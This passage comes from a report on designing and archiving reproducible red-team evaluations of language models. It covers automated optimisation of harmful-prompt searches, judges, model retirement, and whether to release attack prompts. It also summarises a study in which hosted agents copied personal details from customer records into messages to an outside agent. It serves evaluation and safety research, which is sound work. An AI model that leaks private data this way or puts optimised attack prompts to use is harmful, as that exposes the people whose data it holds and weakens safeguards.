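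Sixteen of the papers had a conference badge certifying that others could reuse their materials, but a year later half of these no longer met the badge's requirements. Some had missing files and some had code that did not work.

Angermeir and colleagues also found no sign that naming an exact model version made a study easier to reproduce, but five studies are too few to test this. The paper is inconsistent about the summarising study, listing an exact version for it in a table but stating in the text that its researchers gave none. If the text is right, the log-parsing study was the only one of the five to name an exact version, and it was one of the two that were partly reproduced.

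Neither Angermeir and colleagues nor Sarkar reran a DSPy search or a safety evaluation, so their results are only indirect evidence of how such a rerun would go. Angermeir and colleagues' rules would have excluded Shamsi and colleagues' study before any attempt to rerun it, because the paper comes without code.

Re-optimisation also requires several models to be available. Suppose a study used a different hosted model for each of three roles (proposer, target and judge), and each model has an 80% chance of still being available when a second team begins. If the retirements are independent, the chance that all three remain is 0.8³, or about 51%. A frozen-prompt rerun requires only the target and the judge, so the chance is 64%. Re-scoring with the original judge requires only that model, so the chance is 80%.

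## Ways to design and report an evaluation that can be repeated

When a provider replaces a model, rerunning the old optimised prompt cannot show whether the new model is safer, because a lower score may mean only that the prompt suited the old model better. Testing two prompts on both models can distinguish between these explanations.

### Crossing prompts with models

Let *S*(*p*, *m*, *j*) be the mean harm score of prompt *p* on model *m* under judge *j*. Suppose a team runs a search on model A and obtains prompt *a*. The provider then releases model B, and the same search on B produces prompt *b*. The team tests both prompts on both models with the same judge and held-out requests. The scores in this example are invented.

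| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt *a*, optimised for A | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Prompt *b*, optimised for B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

A team that only reran *a* would see the score fall from 0.35 to 0.20 and might report that harm had dropped by 43%. The new search allows it to split the fall into two parts:

> *S*(*a*, B, *j*) − *S*(*a*, A, *j*) = [*S*(*b*, B, *j*) − *S*(*a*, A, *j*)] + [*S*(*a*, B, *j*) − *S*(*b*, B, *j*)]
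>
> −0.15 = −0.02 + (−0.13)

The −0.02 is the difference between the models when each receives a prompt optimised for it. The −0.13, which is 87% of the apparent safety gain, comes from using a prompt on a model it was not optimised for.

Testing *b* on A can reveal whether the original search on A missed a better prompt. At 0.18, *b* works much worse on A than *a* does, so each prompt seems to suit its own model. If *b* had scored 0.45 on A, the search would have missed a better prompt. The highest known scores would then be 0.45 for A and 0.33 for B, and the case that B is safer would be much stronger.

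For a fair comparison, both searches need the same optimiser, budget and starting instruction. Starting the search on B from *a* is a sensible way to look for B's weaknesses, but it gives B the more thorough search because it builds on the work already done on A. The team should also decide in advance how many searches to run on each model and report all of them. If scores vary between searches with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between one search on A and one on B has a standard error of about 0.07. Five searches on each model reduce it to about 0.03, which is still too large to distinguish a difference of 0.02 from zero.

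If A's score of 0.35 is several months old, A itself may have changed since then. The team can avoid this problem by testing all four combinations in the same week, but has to do so before the provider retires A.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, supports this approach. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model the same way, but to let prompts vary when they want to find out what each model can do. A poorly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do with a better one. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but the reasoning also applies to a search for the most harmful behaviour a prompt can produce.

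As a starting point, NAAIMES also suggests using two to five test items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 150 harmful requests, only 30 to 45 would remain for the final test. The difference of 0.13 in the example would then be less than one and a half standard errors, too small to rule out chance. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items matters more, so a team with a short list would do better to add requests than to rely on the split.

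### Isolating a change of judge

Now suppose the provider retires judge *j* after the test on A, so the team has to score B's answers with a new judge, *k*. If the team kept A's answers, it can score them again with *k*. In this second invented example, A's answers average 0.27 when scored by *k*.

| Answers | Judge *j* | Judge *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, prompt *a* | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Model B, prompt *a* | Not available | 0.20 |

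The answers in the top row are identical, so the fall from 0.35 to 0.27 comes entirely from the judge. The remaining fall, from 0.27 to 0.20, comes from the change in answers, which the team can investigate using the crossed design. Without the stored answers, the team could not have separated the two effects.

Re-scoring does not make the comparison completely fair. The search on A selected *a* for its scores under judge *j*, so *a* may have scored well because of errors that *j* makes and judge *k* does not. A new search on B would select *b* for its scores under *k*, which gives *b* an advantage if *k* also scores the final test. If A is still available, the team can repeat the search on it with *k*. Otherwise, the team can score all the answers with a judge that neither search used.

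### What to archive

Each stored item allows a different kind of repetition.

| Item | What a second team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every answer, with its request | Re-score with any judge or definition of harm |
| Judge's instructions, replies and scores | Recalculate the results and compare judges answer by answer |
| The exact messages that carried the optimised prompt | Rerun the frozen prompt while the target is available |
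| All candidates and their scores on each request | Check why the winner won and how close the others came |
| Code, settings, seeds, lock file and divided list of requests | Repeat the optimisation if the models are available |
| Model identifiers, hosts and time of each call | Match the results to a provider's announced changes |

DSPy saves few of these by default, so the team has to set up most of the logging itself. Storage is rarely an obstacle. A search with 1,600 answers of 5,000 tokens each, at about four characters per token, produces roughly 32 megabytes of text.

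NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who refine prompts record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. In an automated search, a log of candidate prompts and their scores provides most of this. NAAIMES also recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without labels, a second team recomputing the published average might include failed trial runs.

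Some providers return, with each answer, a code that describes the state of their servers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends storing these codes, which OpenAI calls system fingerprints. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, the evaluator knows that the server side changed. However, evaluators cannot use an old fingerprint to restore the earlier configuration, and Baltes and colleagues note that fingerprints change often.

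A published result can become impossible to reproduce if the raw answers are not kept. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, tested Tantular Cyber, a program that scans code for security flaws and uses a local language model to explain them. They counted an explanation as grounded if every line and code name it cited appeared in the evidence given to the model. Their published figure was 57%, compared with 95% for another model, but they can no longer reproduce the 57% figure. They had not kept the individual answers, and the run began before the recorded code version existed.

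The researchers had kept the answers from some other runs, and re-scoring them changed the interpretation of one result. A shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of grounded explanations from 56% to 72%, but the scoring rule left out 8 of the 80 explanations under that prompt because they cited nothing. Counting those 8 as failures gives 52 out of 80, or 65%, so almost half of the apparent improvement came from leaving them out. No one could have found this from the percentages alone. Sarkar also relied on stored outputs to analyse models that the host had withdrawn.

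### A study whose tables need no model calls

Mahapatra (2026) published an unusually complete archive with *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*. The study examined an AI agent that reads a customer record through one protocol and can message an outside agent through another. Mahapatra prepared three versions of each of ten invented records, with a confidential header, a public header or no header, and counted how often the agent copied personal details word for word into its message. Four hosted models each received every version four times, for 480 trials in total.

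| Model | Confidential | No header | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Mahapatra released the raw record of every trial and scored the messages by searching for exact text, so anyone can regenerate the study's tables without contacting OpenAI or Anthropic. A program also checks the paper's numbers against the data and reports an error if any are out of date. Searching for exact text gives the same result every time, but it misses details that the agent paraphrased, so a count of zero does not show that no private information got out.

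Mahapatra published SHA-256 hashes of the raw trial records, the list of software versions, the schedules and the analysis plan. Readers can use the hashes to check their downloaded files, but a hash cannot show that the original data were accurate. It also cannot show that a plan existed before the trials began, unless someone independent recorded the hash beforehand.

The fixed plan made one later decision visible. It called for caution if the rate without a header was "at or near zero" but did not define "near". The analysis code used a limit of 5%, and Mahapatra acknowledged that the plan had not included it. Claude Sonnet 5's rate without a header was 12.5%, above that limit, but Mahapatra still treated it as too low to show whether a confidential header protects the record.

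The archive does not make the hosted models' results repeatable. Mahapatra had run an earlier study on the same four models with only the confidential and public headers. The gap between the two headers was 90 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 in both studies, but it fell from 25 points to 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 12.5 to 25 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each of these changes is a net difference of only five trials in 40, which chance could easily produce. Mahapatra compared the two studies but did not combine their data, because the providers' systems might have changed in between.

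The log also contains the model name that Mahapatra requested and the name that the provider returned. Evaluators who keep both names can detect some substitutions, such as the rerouting of Gemini 2.5 Pro requests, if the returned name is accurate.

An evaluation built on DSPy would need a larger archive than Mahapatra's study, which had no judge or prompt search and therefore no verdicts, candidate prompts or proposer replies to store.

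### How far open-weight models help

Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to include an open-weight model as a baseline, so that other teams can repeat at least part of the study. Storing the weights is not enough, because the program that runs the model may not use the stored copy.

Ghifiardi and Rachman ran their models on their own computer with Ollama. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically switched them to new weight files. This happened partway through the run, so the old files produced the early answers and the new files the rest. The testing program had recorded the files' hash digests only at the start, so the original report listed the old files. Ghifiardi and Rachman now treat the affected results as exploratory. In future tests, they plan to record the digest before and after each request and exclude any answer for which it changed.

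A model's name in Ollama is therefore not enough to identify its weights. Baltes and colleagues suggest reporting the checksum as well. Ghifiardi and Rachman also found the opposite problem, two names for the same weights. Tantular's security model and its general model gave identical outputs for the same fixed request, because the security version differed only in its prompt and settings.

Running a model locally also makes the evaluator responsible for setting it up correctly. NAAIMES warns that quantisation, software bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model in ways that don't show up in an average score. It recommends first running a few items and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

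More fundamentally, an open-weight substitute cannot show how a commercial product behaves. A test of Qwen 3 8B may show that an optimiser can find harmful prompts, but not whether Claude or Gemini, with their own training and filters, would respond to those prompts in the same way. An evaluator making a claim about a particular commercial system has to test that system and accept that the result may become impossible to repeat.

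This limitation matters much less for the judge and the proposer, because the evaluation's conclusions are not about them. If each hosted model has an 80% chance of remaining available, using stored open-weight models as the proposer and judge raises the chance that a second team can repeat the optimisation from about 51% to 80%. But an open-weight judge may be less accurate than the best hosted one, so the team should first compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings.

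An open-weight target can also serve as a control. Suppose a commercial model's score falls from 0.35 to 0.20 over six months, while a stored open-weight model tested with the same prompts, code and judge stays at 0.40. The stable score makes it less likely that a fault in the evaluation software or a change in the judge caused the drop. If both scores had fallen by a similar amount, it would make sense to check the evaluation first.

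### Whether to release attack prompts

A frozen-prompt rerun requires the exact prompt, but a prompt optimised to produce harmful answers may also help people who want those answers. Baltes and colleagues, writing for software engineering researchers, require them to publish all their prompts, with exceptions for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. Prompts in that field are seldom dangerous, and the exceptions do not mention misuse. NAAIMES asks evaluators to document the methods and effects of any attempts to bypass safeguards, but does not ask them to publish the prompts.

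| | Full release | Access on request | Published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rerun the prompt | Anyone | Teams that the holder approves | Nobody without a copy from the original team |
| Protection against misuse | None | Depends on how well the holder checks requests and on recipients keeping the prompt private | Strong, if the text is hard to guess |
| Main weakness | Nobody can take the prompt back | The holder may stop answering requests | A hash confirms the text but not the score |

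The best argument for full release is that withholding the prompt may achieve little. Anyone with the software, a list of requests and a modest budget can run a similar search, and a provider can strengthen its safeguards once it knows about the prompt. Full release also lets critics test the result without asking the original team for permission. However, a finished prompt saves an attacker the money and skill needed for a search, and it may work on models that the team never tested. In the invented example, *a* still scored 0.20 on model B.

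The more useful a prompt is for replication, the riskier it tends to be to release. Prompts for open-weight models are the most useful, because the weights can stay the same for years, and the hardest to make safe, because developers cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting until a hosted model is retired reduces the risk of releasing a prompt for it, but by then nobody can rerun the prompt on that model.

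Access on request is probably the best compromise for prompts that still work on widely used models. An institution such as a university archive or a government AI institute could keep the prompts and decide who may use them. Access should not depend on a single researcher, who may change jobs or stop replying to emails.

When access to a prompt is restricted, a published hash lets a team that receives the prompt privately check that it exactly matches the one in the study. The original team should calculate the hash from the exact messages sent to the model, because these may differ from the saved instruction. If the prompt is short, someone could guess it and use the hash to confirm the guess. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, provided that the team shares the string only with approved users.

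Evaluators can also publish the judge's score for each answer while withholding the prompts and answers. Readers could then recalculate the mean, work out the attack success rate at any cut-off and count the requests whose results changed between two runs. The risk of misuse would be small, but readers could not check from the scores alone whether the judge was right.

### What guidelines require

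Baltes and colleagues distinguish what researchers must do from what they should do. Researchers must publish their prompts and explain how they chose any worked examples in them. They must also report the model version, the date of the study and the settings they chose that affect the model's output. Shamsi and colleagues' report would fail several of these requirements, since it omits the study date, the optimised prompts and exact identifiers for the hosted models.

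For most types of study, Baltes and colleagues recommend but do not require publishing the models' full answers. This seems too weak for evaluations of hosted models, which providers may soon retire. Baltes and colleagues also recommend repeating experiments and reporting how much the results vary.

In medicine, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES designed its own document to complement the NIST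 draft and also refers readers to guidance from the UK AI Security Institute on getting the best performance from a model.

Evaluators who optimise attack prompts have to combine these sources. NAAIMES discusses automatic prompt optimisation but leaves out adversarial testing. Baltes and colleagues and TRIPOD-LLM address other fields. A suitable standard would also need to cover the candidate prompts, the scores that guided the search and rules for access to dangerous material.

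Studies of compliance suggest that publishing a guideline does not ensure that researchers follow it. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology papers published between November 2022 and December 2024.

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
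| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Number of times the researchers asked each question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or a similar setting | 16.7% |

The share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% before TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024 to 30.3% afterwards, while the share with only some of their prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. This does not show that the guideline made reporting worse, because Suh and colleagues had only about five months of later papers, and many of the researchers who wrote them had probably finished their work before they could have read the guideline.

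Smaller reviews found similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None reported its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to review 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of the model and prompts and seldom shared code.

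The evidence closest to safety evaluation comes from computer security. Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 security and software-engineering papers from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one methodological problem specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems that Evertz and colleagues found.

Journals and conferences could enforce the requirements more strictly. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing model version or setting as a minor correction and rarely as a reason to reject a paper. This is reasonable if the researchers still have the information, but they can't add details they never recorded, so the checklist is most useful before the first model call.
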